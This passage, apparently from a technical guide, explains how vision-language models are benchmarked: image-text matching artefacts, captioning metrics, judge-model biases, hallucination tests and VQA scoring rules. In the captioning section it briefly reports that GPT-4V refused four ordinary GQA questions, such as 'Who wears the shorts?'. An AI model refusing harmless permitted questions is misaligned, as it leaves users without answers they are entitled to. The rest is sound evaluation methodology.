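This extra training raised the base SigLIP from 67.0% to 72.5% on Winoground and from 81.5% to 89.4% on MMVP-VLM, a set of image pairs that look different to people but that CLIP encodes similarly. GPT-4.1 scored 88.5% on MMVP-VLM. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the small model surpasses it, but the lead is about as large as the variation between runs, and only SigLIP had the extra training. Tests with one image and several captions are better evidence for the method, because GroupMatch and the group score are identical on them. Accuracy rose on these tests too, by up to 85.7% in relative terms on Kamath and colleagues' photographs of rearranged objects.

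The result is no longer zero-shot, even in the weakest sense, because the tester trained the model for this task on the test images and captions, although no person supplied the answers. The grouping also reveals that each caption fits exactly one of two images. When the researchers removed the groups and matched all the images with all the captions at once, the base SigLIP paired 44.4% correctly before training and 46.8% after.

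The researchers write that they went outside their usual range for the starting threshold where this improved performance, and that they altered the training images for certain combinations of model and dataset. If they measured performance on the test set, the correct pairings also influenced the training indirectly through these choices. Such results belong in a separate column from zero-shot scores, as in the table above.

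### Wrong captions that give themselves away

Winoground is small because experts made it by hand. Larger tests usually pair an image with its real caption and a wrong one written by a program. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ARO this way. Its relation test has 23,937 cases, such as "the horse is eating the grass" against "the grass is eating the horse", and its attribute test has 28,748. In a third part, the model has to pick the original caption over four shuffled versions, so chance is 20%. On attributes, where chance is 50%, CLIP scored 62% and BLIP, an early model that can also generate captions, scored 88%. On relations, most models were near or below chance.

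Models can often reject the wrong caption without seeing the image, because it describes something implausible, such as grass eating a horse. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, gave the captions from several such tests to two text-only models, one that judges plausibility and one that checks grammar. On nine of ten tasks, a text-only model beat the best of 17 CLIP models. Lin, Chen and colleagues found that scoring by caption likelihood gives near-perfect results on ARO for the same reason.

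Hsieh and colleagues then built SugarCrepe, with 7,512 cases based on COCO. They instructed ChatGPT to write wrong captions that were sensible and fluent, and people removed any that happened to be true. They also balanced the set so that two text-only models preferred the wrong caption as often as the right one.

This closed the loopholes that those two models exposed, but others remained. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) tested more models without the images, including LLaMA-2, an ordinary language model, and BlindCap, a captioning model that they fine-tuned on COCO captions. Random guessing gives 50%.

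| How the wrong caption differs | CLIP, with image | LLaMA-2, no image | BlindCap, no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added attribute | 68.2% | 93.6% | 99.3% |
| Added object | 77.2% | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Replaced attribute | 80.0% | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| Replaced relation | 69.2% | 67.4% | 81.6% |
| Replaced object | 90.9% | 46.3% | 71.6% |
| Swapped attributes | 64.0% | 69.5% | 78.4% |
| Swapped objects | 61.4% | 68.7% | 74.4% |
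| Average | 72.9% | 70.9% | 82.4% |

LLaMA-2 scores high on added words mostly because each extra word lowers a sentence's probability, which favors the shorter, original caption. When the researchers corrected for length, its score on added attributes fell to 51.6%. BlindCap has also learned the style of COCO captions, and in SugarCrepe the right caption always comes from COCO, while ChatGPT wrote the wrong one. Even without the fine-tuning on COCO, BlindCap averages 79.0%.

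Filtering out the examples that one text-only model can solve doesn't stop other text-only models from doing well on the rest. The grammar checker used to build SugarCrepe scores only 52.7% on it, but a related model trained to recognise duplicate questions scores 68.5%, and the language model Flan-T5 scores 79.5%.

These artefacts don't prove that any particular model ignores the image. CLIP beats BlindCap by 19 points on replaced objects, so it uses the image there. But the artefacts are more likely to inflate the scores of multimodal language models than CLIP's, because their language model is good at spotting odd sentences. A high SugarCrepe score from caption likelihood therefore means little without the no-image baseline, which is the same model's score when the image is withheld.

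Winoground doesn't have this weakness, because each of its captions is right for one image and wrong for the other. A model that ignores the images gives a caption the same score with both, so it fails every item. For this reason, Udandarao and colleagues recommend scoring several images and captions together.

Researchers still use the older tests. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports that its version of CLIP improves on the original by 21.9% on ARO's word-order test and by 8.3% on SugarCrepe. Part of the word-order gain could come from learning to prefer fluent sentences. *Auto-Comp* (2026) also generates wrong captions by program, but it checks them with a language model that doesn't see the images. It reports no such artefacts. The SugarCrepe results are a reason to repeat this check with several text-only models.

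### Changing one detail in the picture

Winoground uses the same words in both captions, but its paired images differ in background, lighting and layout. Delisle and Perona (2026) calculate in *CompoSET* that the two images in earlier tests differ in 97% of their pixels on average. A model could therefore match images to captions correctly by using a difference unrelated to the one the captions describe.

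CompoSET starts from 80 generated realistic scenes, in which an image model changed one detail at a time, such as turning a red metal tin blue. Each edit changes only 8% of the pixels on average. One of the two researchers checked every edited image by eye, and they discarded 22.4% of the attempts. The finished set has 1,776 items covering 16 kinds of change, including colour, number, position and pose.

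All 22 dual-encoder models that Delisle and Perona tested scored at or below chance on Winoground's three measures. The objection from Zhu and colleagues to these measures applies here too, and the vectors may still contain some trace of the edit. However, the strict measures are the relevant ones for searching a large collection, because the user has only the ranking to rely on. Delisle and Perona score multimodal language models separately and don't rank them against the dual-encoder models, since a probability of "yes" and a vector similarity are different kinds of score.

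## Captioning

In a captioning test, the model writes a caption for an image, whereas in an image-text matching test it is given the captions. A photograph has too many correct descriptions to list in an answer key, so testers compare the model's caption with ones people wrote for the same image, ask people or a judge model which of two captions is better, or check the caption for particular facts.

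### Metrics for ten-word sentences

Chen, Fang and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO Captions*, 2015) collected five human reference captions for each image in COCO Captions, and 40 for each of 5,000 test images. They told the writers to use at least eight words, describe the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details. Flickr30k also has five captions per image (*From Show to Tell*, 2021).

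Four metrics became standard, and all measure overlap with the reference captions. BLEU measures the share of the caption's one- to four-word sequences that also occur in a reference, and penalizes captions that are too short. METEOR pairs the caption's words with those of the closest reference. Synonyms and different forms of a word count as matches, and the score is lower when the matching words are scattered or out of order. CIDEr gives more weight to word sequences that are rare in the dataset. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations described in the captions, regardless of wording.

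In *SPICE*, Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) looked beyond word sequences because shared wording is not a reliable sign of shared meaning. Older metrics treat a caption about a girl on a tennis court and one about a giraffe in a field as similar if both contain "standing on top of a". Two captions of the same picture can have no words in common if one mentions a pot of diced veggies and the other a pan of chopped vegetables.

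Metrics differed widely in how well they matched human judgements of 15 entries in the 2015 COCO captioning contest and of human captions. The correlation with the share of captions that people rated at least as good as a human one was 0.88 for SPICE, 0.53 for METEOR, 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.05 for BLEU-4, the version of BLEU that uses sequences of up to four words. BLEU-4 also had a correlation of −0.63 with how detailed people found the captions, so more detailed captions tended to score lower even when they were a single sentence.

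The scores also depend on the number of reference captions. When Chen and colleagues scored an extra human caption for each test image, BLEU-4 was 0.217 with five references and 0.471 with 40.

### How a wrong caption can beat a correct one

CIDEr turns each sentence into a list of weights, one for every word sequence (n-gram) of a given length:

weight = share of the sentence's n-grams × log(all images / images whose references contain the n-gram)

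A word such as "a", which occurs in the references for nearly every image, gets a weight close to zero. CIDEr then takes the cosine similarity between the caption's weights and those of each reference, averages over the references, and averages again over n-grams of one, two, three and four words. The COCO evaluation server uses a variant called CIDEr-D, which also multiplies each similarity by a length penalty:

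penalty = exp(−d² / 72)

where d is the difference in length, in words, between the caption and the reference.

Suppose the only reference for the desk photograph is "a cat sleeping on a desk beside a laptop", which has nine words. One model writes "a dog sleeping on a desk beside a laptop". Another writes "A tabby cat is asleep at the far left of a wide wooden desk, and an open silver laptop stands in the middle beside a white coffee mug", which is correct and has 28 words.

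For simplicity, this calculation uses only single words, with equal weight for nouns, verbs and adjectives and no weight for function words. The reference has four weighted words. The dog caption also has four and shares three of them, so its similarity is 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75. It is the same length as the reference, so there is no penalty. The long caption has 16 weighted words and shares "cat", "desk" and "laptop", which gives 3/√(4 × 16) = 0.375. It is 19 words longer than the reference, so the penalty multiplies this by 0.0066, leaving 0.0025. The dog caption scores 300 times as high as the long caption, despite naming the wrong animal. Including longer n-grams would widen the gap, because the dog caption shares most of the reference's phrases.

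Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed CIDEr to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people write, and they noted that people don't always like the most typical caption best. CIDEr-D correctly gives a low score to a 28-word description because it is unlike a COCO caption, but the score doesn't measure accuracy.

SPICE also lowers the score of a long caption, although it has no length penalty. If the references contain five facts and a caption states all five along with ten others, its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/3, so its F1 is 0.50. A caption that states only three of the five facts gets 0.75.

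### GPT-4V in 2023

Both problems appeared as soon as researchers tested GPT-4V. *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4V with Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model, on 20 random items from each of eight datasets. GPT-4V's CIDEr scores on both captioning datasets were close to zero, so the researchers used SPICE instead. They also judged every output by hand. The first two rows of the table cover captioning and the rest cover question answering.

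| Dataset | GPT-4V, automatic | Qwen-VL-Chat, automatic | GPT-4V, by hand | Qwen-VL-Chat, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nocaps | 15.9 | 16.2 | 17/20 | 15/20 |
| Flickr30k | 15.2 | 17.3 | 19/20 | 17/20 |
| VQAv2 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 16/20 | 15/20 |
| OKVQA | 5.0 | 38.0 | 18/20 | 16/20 |
| GQA | 10.0 | 40.0 | 11/20 | 15/20 |
| ScienceQA | 85.0 | 70.0 | 17/20 | 14/20 |
| VizWiz | 23.0 | 36.0 | 17/20 | 14/20 |
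| OCR-VQA | 0.0 | 70.0 | 20/20 | 19/20 |

On six of the eight datasets, including Flickr30k and VizWiz, Qwen-VL-Chat scores higher on the automatic metric, but GPT-4V scores higher when the answers are graded by hand. GPT-4V answered questions in full sentences. When asked which kind of watercraft was under an aeroplane, for example, it replied that they were sailboats, but the scoring rule accepted only "sailboat". On ScienceQA the two methods agree (17 of 20 is 85%), probably because its questions are multiple choice and leave little room for differences in wording. GQA is the only dataset where GPT-4V scores lower under both methods. It refused to answer four of the 20 questions, including "Who wears the shorts?"

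The samples are too small to show that GPT-4V was the better model. In the manual evaluation, it led Qwen-VL-Chat by two captions on Flickr30k. Over all eight datasets, the researchers accepted 135 of its 160 outputs and 125 of Qwen-VL-Chat's, a difference that chance could explain. Whichever model was better, the automatic scores clearly failed, since the VQAv2 metric gave zero to a set of answers even though the researchers accepted 16 out of 20. The researchers hadn't adjusted their prompts, and acknowledged that asking for a particular format could have helped.

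A further test with Flickr30k supports this. When the prompt included three worked examples, GPT-4V wrote shorter captions and its SPICE score rose from 15.2 to 17.5, slightly above Qwen-VL-Chat's. The researchers still accepted 19 of 20 captions.

### Asking people which description is better

By 2025 most models wrote a paragraph when asked to describe an image. In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) first asked annotators to rate these descriptions from 1 to 5, but the annotators often disagreed because most descriptions covered the main content. The researchers then showed them two anonymous descriptions of the same image and asked which was better. The annotators looked for precision and important details, and penalised invented objects heavily. If two descriptions were similar in quality but one was noticeably too long, they were told to prefer the shorter one.

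The researchers collected 6,522 of these judgements between October 2024 and February 2025. The judgements covered 14 models and the human-written descriptions that came with the images. The images are everyday scenes from the DOCCI dataset. Each judgement took 142 seconds on average.

A Bradley-Terry model turns the judgements into a ranking. It gives each competitor a strength s, such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

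and chooses the strengths that best fit all the results. With equal strengths the probability is 50%, and with a lead of 0.4 it is 60%. The method also works when some pairs have met more often than others, which matters here because the platform favoured pairs whose order was still uncertain.

GPT-4o did as well as the human descriptions or better. Most open models were well behind, apart from InternVL2-26B. None of the 14 models is current, so the ranking itself is now mainly of historical interest.

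"Human level" here means that annotators liked the descriptions as much as the human-written ones in DOCCI. Some DOCCI writers missed details that GPT-4o mentioned, so a more careful writer could have set a higher standard. Good models also made mistakes that few people would make. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, read a clock showing about 1:07 as 1:53.

Two annotators agreed on 78.2% of the 400 pairs that Cheng and colleagues used as a check. The figure is 68.3% in the table that compares people with metrics, which allows ties. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to different views of which parts of a picture matter. No metric can be expected to match individual judgements much more often than people match each other.

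### Why good agreement can still give a bad ranking

The researchers then used various metrics to judge the same pairs. They measured how often each metric agreed with the annotators and how well its ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking. CLIPScore uses CLIP's image-text matching score as a caption metric.

| Judge or metric | Agreement on single pairs | Rank correlation over models |
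|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 68.3% | not reported |
| GPT-4o with a human reference | 62.7% | 0.943 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 0.930 |
| Longer caption wins | 58.5% | 0.710 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.785 |
| VDC-Score | 55.7% | 0.890 |
| BLEU-4 | 47.4% | 0.424 |
| SPICE | 41.7% | 0.275 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | −0.279 |
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.574 |

SPICE, the best metric for the short captions of 2015, is now among the worst, and CIDEr's ranking of the models is partly reversed. METEOR matches human judgments slightly more often than VDC-Score, which checks a caption against questions drawn from a reference, but METEOR ranks the models less accurately.

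A metric that agrees with people on most images can still rank two models wrongly, because random errors cancel out over many images but errors that favour one model add up. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60 of 100 images. One metric disagrees with them on 20 images, always in favour of B, perhaps because B writes longer captions. It gives A 40 wins and B 60, so it ranks them wrongly despite 80% agreement. Another metric disagrees on 30 images, 18 that people gave to A and 12 that they gave to B. It gives A 54 wins and B 46, so it ranks them correctly with 70% agreement.

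To measure this bias, Cheng and colleagues compared each model's win rate under a metric with its win rate under human judgement. The average difference was 8.2 points with METEOR as the metric and 4.4 with GPT-4o.

CapArena-Auto is an automatic benchmark in which GPT-4o compares a model's descriptions of 600 images with those of three baseline models. GPT-4o sees the image and a human description of it. A model scores +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and a full test costs about $4. The benchmark's ranking of 14 models has a correlation of 0.943 with the human ranking, but the judge agreed with people on only about 63% of single pairs. Even with that correlation, a typical model could be one or two places off. The benchmark can therefore place a model roughly, but it can't settle the order of closely matched models or decide which of two captions is better.

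### Biases of judge models

Researchers had begun using language models to score captions two years earlier. In *CLAIR* (Chan, Petryk and colleagues, 2023), a text-only model receives the caption and the references and rates from 0 to 100 how likely it is that they describe the same image. On Flickr8K-Expert, a set of short captions with expert ratings, CLAIR with GPT-3.5 had a rank correlation of 0.616 with human ratings, compared with 0.449 for SPICE and 0.439 for CIDEr. The correlation between human raters was 0.736. Because the model doesn't receive the image, it can't distinguish true details that the references omit from invented ones.

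Model judges have several known biases, though most of the evidence comes from text answers. Lianmin Zheng and co-authors found in 2023 that Claude and GPT-3.5 preferred a longer rewording with no new information more than 90% of the time. GPT-4 gave the same verdict when the order of the two answers was reversed for only about two thirds of pairs. In captioning, length is hard to separate from quality, since longer descriptions often do contain more information. Always choosing the longer caption matched people's preferences on 58.5% of the CapArena pairs, only about four points less often than GPT-4o.

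A judge may also favour a familiar style, or its own outputs. Zheng and co-authors saw signs that GPT-4 and Claude favour their own outputs, but considered their data too limited to establish this. Captions carry enough stylistic information to make such preferences possible. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), a small text classifier identified with 99.5% accuracy which of four models had written a caption, against 25% by chance. This doesn't prove that judges use such clues. But CapArena-Auto uses GPT-4o as its judge and as one of its three baselines, and also ranks it, so a preference for GPT-4o's style could affect the scores in several ways.

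Testers have tried several remedies:

- Showing each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the verdict stays the same removes most of the effect of position, at twice the cost.
- Telling the judge to penalise padding, or correcting win rates statistically for length, reduces the length bias. The correction can also remove some of the credit that a fuller description deserves.
- Averaging judges from different developers dilutes each one's preferences. Chan and colleagues averaged GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM, which raised the correlation on Flickr8K-Expert from 0.616 to 0.627. On another dataset, GPT-3.5 alone did slightly better than the average.
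- Giving the judge a human description helped GPT-4o's ranking of models in CapArena a little, but not its agreement on single pairs.

*Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) uses a judge model to compare each model's captions with those of Qwen3-VL-8B, repeats the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, and tests both judges against human preferences. A second judge is most informative when it comes from a different developer, because related models may favor the same kinds of captions.

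### Checking what a caption contains

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that judges reward exhaustive captions, and that the judges' scores change with the prompt and when the developer updates the model. *CaptionQA* instead measures how well a caption can replace the image. A multimodal model describes each of 657 images, including ordinary photographs, documents, shopping pages and robot scenes. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, then answers about 50 multiple-choice questions per image using only the description.

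A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. On most questions, the text-only model can also choose "cannot answer", which scores 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of options. With four options that is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 expected from guessing, so a caption loses less by omitting a fact than by getting it wrong.

When questions had to be answered from their captions instead of the image, the strongest closed models lost 9.2 to 16.4 points and open models lost 11 to 32.4. Models that do equally well on ordinary image questions can have very different caption scores. Yang and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which differ by about 1% on ordinary questions, while the difference in caption scores can reach 32%. Because the prompt said only "Describe this image in detail", a model may leave out details it can recognize, so the score depends on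 what it includes in the caption as well as what it recognizes.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, report omissions and errors separately. They had people write very long descriptions of 300 images and broke these into checklists of single facts. A text-only judge marks each fact as right, wrong or not mentioned in a model's caption:

coverage = (right + wrong) / all facts on the list

precision = right / (right + wrong)

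If a caption mentions 30 of 50 facts and gets 24 of them right, its coverage is 60% and its precision 80%. Among the open models, coverage ranged from 41.2% to 68.5% and precision from 45.1% to 86.1%, and models with higher coverage didn't always have higher precision. A single quality score would not show that the 1-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 covered more than the 8-billion version (48.3% against 46.5%) but was less precise.

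However, the precision formula misses some errors because it counts only facts on the checklist. If a caption mentions a dog that isn't in the picture, and no checklist item concerns a dog, the mistake doesn't lower the precision score.

### Invented objects

CHAIR looks for exactly this kind of mistake. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, use a list of synonyms to match the words of a caption to COCO's 80 object classes. An object counts as invented if neither COCO's object labels nor the human captions for the image include it. The metric has two versions:

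CHAIRᵢ = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

Older metrics such as CIDEr can give a caption a higher score for mentioning an object that isn't in the image. In one example, a picture shows a woman talking on a phone. The caption that also put her on a nonexistent bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, and the one that didn't scored 0.54. When researchers trained the TopDown captioning model directly to maximise CIDEr, its score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of captions with an invented object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

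CHAIR misses hallucinated objects outside COCO's 80 classes, as well as wrong colours, numbers, positions and actions. Suppose a model's caption for the desk photograph correctly mentions the cat and the laptop, but also mentions a potted plant and a lamp that aren't there. CHAIRᵢ is 1/3 because COCO has a class for potted plants but none for lamps, so the lamp is not counted.

It also depends heavily on how much the model writes. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du et al., 2023) tried two prompts that mean nearly the same thing, one asking for "a short caption" and the other for "a brief description".

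| Model | Words, caption prompt | CHAIRₛ, caption prompt | Words, description prompt | CHAIRₛ, description prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 64.3 | 32.7% | 90.7 | 62.7% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 | 15.0% | 45.7 | 36.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 | 9.5% | 116.2 | 31.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 | 3.7% | 7.5 | 3.4% |

InstructBLIP looks the most reliable, but its captions were only about eight words long, which left few chances to invent anything. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore reports CHAIR together with recall, the share of the objects present that the caption mentions. Researchers still use CHAIR for long descriptions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for instance, prompts for a detailed description with a limit of 512 tokens. Such results are comparable only when the prompt and the length limit are the same.

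Li and colleagues proposed POPE to avoid the effect of caption length. It asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. It chooses the absent objects at random, by how common they are in the dataset, or by how often they appear with the objects in the image. The last version, called adversarial, is the hardest because a model that relies on which objects usually appear together will answer yes when asked about a refrigerator in a kitchen that doesn't have one.

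Three of the first five models tested (mPLUG-Owl, LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT) answered yes to almost every question. With random objects, mPLUG-Owl answered yes 96% of the time and was right on 53% of the questions, but its F1 was 68%. When half the correct answers are yes, always answering yes gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%, so a model can get an F1 in the sixties without using the image.

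POPE doesn't test whether a model adds absent objects to a description unprompted. A model may correctly say there is no bench when asked and still mention one in its caption. Cheng and colleagues found that POPE scores barely distinguished models that differed clearly in detailed captioning.

Even a yes-or-no answer needs an output mapping. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with a rule that compares the model's scores for two vocabulary entries, "yes" and "no" in lower case with no space in front. On all 9,000 questions, the model answered "Yes" or "No" with a space in front, which are different entries. On the adversarial questions, the rule counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as yes, and the F1 was 76.1%. Including the other spellings in the rule raised the F1 to 82.2% for the same answers.

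That 6.1-point difference is larger than the improvement on adversarial questions reported in five of the six papers Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed on reducing invented objects. The improvements may be real, but they can't be compared across papers because none of the six describes how the answers were read. For four of the five models Jayakumar and Thilak tested, searching the generated text for "yes" or "no" gave the same result as the corrected rule. For the fifth, InstructBLIP, the search picked up the wrong part of the text and counted every answer as yes.

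## Visual question answering: how answers are scored

The standard rule for scoring visual question answering (VQA) was written for models that had learned to answer the way the annotators did. It often fails for other models, even though most VQA answers are only a word or two long and should therefore be easier to score than captions.

### Ten answers per question

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, introduced both the first large dataset for this task and its scoring rule. Ten people answered each question, and an answer that n of them gave earns

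credit = min(n/3, 1)

VQAv2, the 2017 revision that became the classic test, also has ten answers per question and uses the same rule.

Suppose the question about the desk photograph is "What is the cat lying on?" Six people answer "desk", two "table", one "wood" and one "wooden desk". The formula gives "table" a credit of 2/3, or 0.67, but the official score is 0.6. The reason is that a person's own answer can be compared with only nine others, so the evaluation code also compares a model's answer with nine people at a time. It leaves out each of the ten in turn and averages the results. In two of the ten cases it leaves out someone who said "table", so one match remains and the credit is 1/3. In the other eight cases both matches remain and the credit is 2/3:

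score = (2 × 1/3 + 8 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.6

The same calculation gives 0.3 for one matching person, 0.9 for three and 1 for four or more.

In *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018) point out odd consequences of this scoring rule. If four people answer "yes" and six answer "no", both answers get full marks. If no answer has four votes, no model can get full marks. People scored 83.3% overall on the first version of the dataset, and 72.7% on questions whose answer is neither a number nor yes or no.

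Before comparing answers, the code standardizes them. The steps listed in VQA's *Results Format Overview* include converting text to lower case, turning number words into digits, and removing articles and most punctuation, so "Two." matches "2". These steps rarely cause problems, but if applied as written, they would also delete a minus sign, so −5 would match 5.

### What the rule assumed

Exact matching was a reasonable choice in 2015. The annotators were told to give a brief phrase instead of a sentence, and 89% of their answers were a single word. The best model in the original paper chose from the 1,000 most common answers in the training data, which covered 83% of all answers people gave. It couldn't answer in a sentence, and it had learned which words the annotators preferred. Agrawal and colleagues decided against measuring similarity of meaning because such measures tend to group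 "left" with "right".

A model tested zero-shot may never have learned these habits. "The cat is lying on a desk" gets no credit, and neither does "desktop". In the small 2023 test of GPT-4V described under captioning, people accepted most of a set of answers that scored zero under the VQAv2 rule.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, found the same problem with GPT-4o. It scored 32% on VQAv2 by the official rule and 88% after people corrected the scoring errors. The researchers also attribute about 66% of GPT-4o's apparent errors to the scoring, which would suggest a corrected score nearer 77%. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but by either figure the rule marked more than half of the model's correct answers wrong. Across 12 models, the official scores had a rank correlation of only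 0.09 with those of a judge model that agreed closely with people, so they were almost useless for ranking.

### Asking for short answers

The simplest fix is to ask for one word or a short phrase. This prevents full-sentence answers if the model follows the instruction, but GPT-4o's 32% came from a prompt that already asked for "short words or phrases if possible". A stricter instruction might have worked better. It could also stop a model from writing out its reasoning before it answers.

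Brevity doesn't help when a short answer is correct but worded differently. Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, examined 400 answers that the rule had marked wrong or nearly wrong although at least four of five people accepted them. The answers came from BLIP-2 and PromptCap, two early models. In 34% of the cases the question had several good answers, and in 21% the model had used a synonym. Another 28% were too wordy, too detailed or not detailed enough, and a brevity prompt could fix only some of these. (An answer could fall into more than one group.)

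Tidying the text more thoroughly would also recover little, because only about 6% of the missed answers differed just in word form or formatting, such as "rectangle" for "rectangular" or "white and blue" for "blue and white". A softer version of the rule, which gives partial credit for similar spelling, raised the correlation with human judgements from 0.60 to 0.64, but it can also reward a wrong word spelled like the right one. Two measures based on text vectors did worse than exact matching, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.57.

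The scoring rule is too strict much more often than it is too generous. Among about 22,100 answers, Mañas and colleagues found 3,601 that people accepted but that received little or no credit under the rule, and 379 that people rejected but that received most or all of the credit.

### Extracting the answer from a longer reply

Another fix is to let the model answer in free form and then extract the answer from its reply. This is most common with multiple-choice questions, where the program searches the reply for a letter or the text of an option. If fixed rules find neither, a language model can match the reply to an option.

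In *MMBench*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) measured how much this second step matters. The benchmark has 3,217 multiple-choice questions on 20 abilities. The table shows accuracy on its development set with matching rules alone, and with GPT-4 added to read the replies that the rules couldn't handle.

| Model | Rules only | Rules and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 82.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4V | 81.5% | 85.1% |
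| Gemini Pro Vision | 81.8% | 82.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 64.5% | 79.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 73.3% | 76.9% |
| MiniCPM-V | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| VisualGLM-6B | 39.9% | 63.1% |

Qwen-VL-Plus scores lower than Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniCPM-V when answers are scored by rules alone, but higher than both when GPT-4 is also used for scoring. Its rule-based score mostly reflected whether it answered in the expected format.

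GPT-4 chose the same option as people in 91.5% of cases. If it was wrong in the other 8.5%, the effect on a model's total depends on how many of that model's replies GPT-4 had to process. The rules could match 92% of GPT-4V's replies, so these errors would affect fewer than 1% of its answers. They would affect about 3% of VisualGLM-6B's answers.

An extractor can also supply an answer that the model never gave. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) therefore tells its GPT-based extractor not to solve the question or correct the reasoning, and counts refusals and replies with no clear answer as wrong. A smaller model can also serve as the extractor. *SEAM* (2025) uses the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 when its rules fail to extract an answer, and reports highly consistent results when other language models do the extraction.

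### Multiple choice and rotated options

Multiple choice avoids most disputes about wording, but choosing an answer is easier than producing one. The best model in the original VQA paper scored 57.8% on open-ended questions and 62.7% when given 18 options.

The difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends on its wrong options, as it does in object recognition. Zhang, Su and colleagues built AutoConverter, which uses several copies of GPT-4o to turn an open question into a four-way choice. Some copies propose wrong options based on typical mistakes, such as misreading the image, and others review them and select the hardest. On MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions, four models averaged 40.7% with these options, 41.8% with the original human-written ones and 46.0% with options generated by a simple prompt.

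An option meant to be wrong may also be right. GPT-4o therefore rates every converted question from 1 to 5 on whether it has a single correct answer, and the system rewrites questions rated below 4. People checked 2,400 questions and found that 95% of those rated 5 were valid, but only 84% of those rated 4. Without the rewriting step, the four models' average fell to 37.8%, but the validity ratings also fell, so some of the extra difficulty presumably came from faulty questions.

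A model may also prefer one answer position, such as option A. Liu, Duan and colleagues control for this by repeating each question with the options rotated. For "How many apples are there in the image?", the options might be 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the first round, then 3, 2, 1 and 4, and so on until each has been in every position. The model gets credit only if it is right in all four rounds. A model that always chose A would score about 25% in an ordinary test and zero here. Random guessing would pass a four-option question once in 256 tries on average.

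Rotation requires up to four times as many queries and heavily penalizes occasional errors. A model that is right 95% of the time in each of four rounds, with independent errors, would pass only 81% of the questions. A rotated score therefore can't be compared with an ordinary one. On *CHOICE* (2024), a benchmark of satellite and aerial images, rotation lowered Phi3-Vision's accuracy by 9 to 21 points, depending on the ability tested. Models built specially for such images generally lost the most.

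Rotating the answer options can't correct a wrong answer key. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and Katkov, 2026) flagged 134 questions on which every model with a readable answer chose the same option and the key marked it wrong. The models may share a mistake on some of these, so a person would have to check each one.

### Judge models for short answers

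A language model used as a judge can accept synonyms without a list of options. LAVE, the version by Mañas and colleagues, gives the judge the question, the human answers, the answer being scored and eight worked examples. The judge writes a short justification and then a rating r of 1, 2 or 3, which becomes a score of (r − 1)/2. It doesn't see the image, and adding a human-written caption made little difference overall.

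The researchers had five people judge each answer and compared their judgements with scores from the official rule and from LAVE, which used GPT-3.5 as the judge. The table shows rank correlations with the human judgements. VG-QA has one reference answer per question, and OK-VQA asks questions that require outside knowledge.

| Model tested | Dataset | VQA rule | LAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, zero-shot | VQAv2 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
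| BLIP-2, zero-shot | VG-QA | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| BLIP-2, zero-shot | OK-VQA | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| PromptCap | VQAv2 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| BLIP, trained on VG-QA | VQAv2 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| BLIP, trained on VQAv2 | OK-VQA | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| All nine combinations | | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The judge helps most where there is only one reference answer and hardly at all on BLIP's answers to VQAv2 and OK-VQA. BLIP was wrong more often than the other two models, and exact matching is good at rejecting wrong answers. The judge accepted some wrong answers, such as "sink" for what kind of sink a picture showed and "refrigerator" for what a device generally does.

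Newer judges agree more closely with people. The GPT-4o judge that Zhang, Su and colleagues used on VQAv2 had an agreement of 0.95 with human scores. But they developed it from human corrections of GPT-4o's answers, so it may be less accurate when scoring other models' answers.

The same study found that updates to a judge can change its scores. The researchers used the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o to grade the same answers from 12 models on MM-Vet, a test with long open answers. The ranking was identical, but the August scores were consistently 6% higher, mainly because that version gave nearly correct answers 1.0 instead of 0.9. A model graded by the August version would therefore seem better than one graded by the May version even if their answers were equally good.

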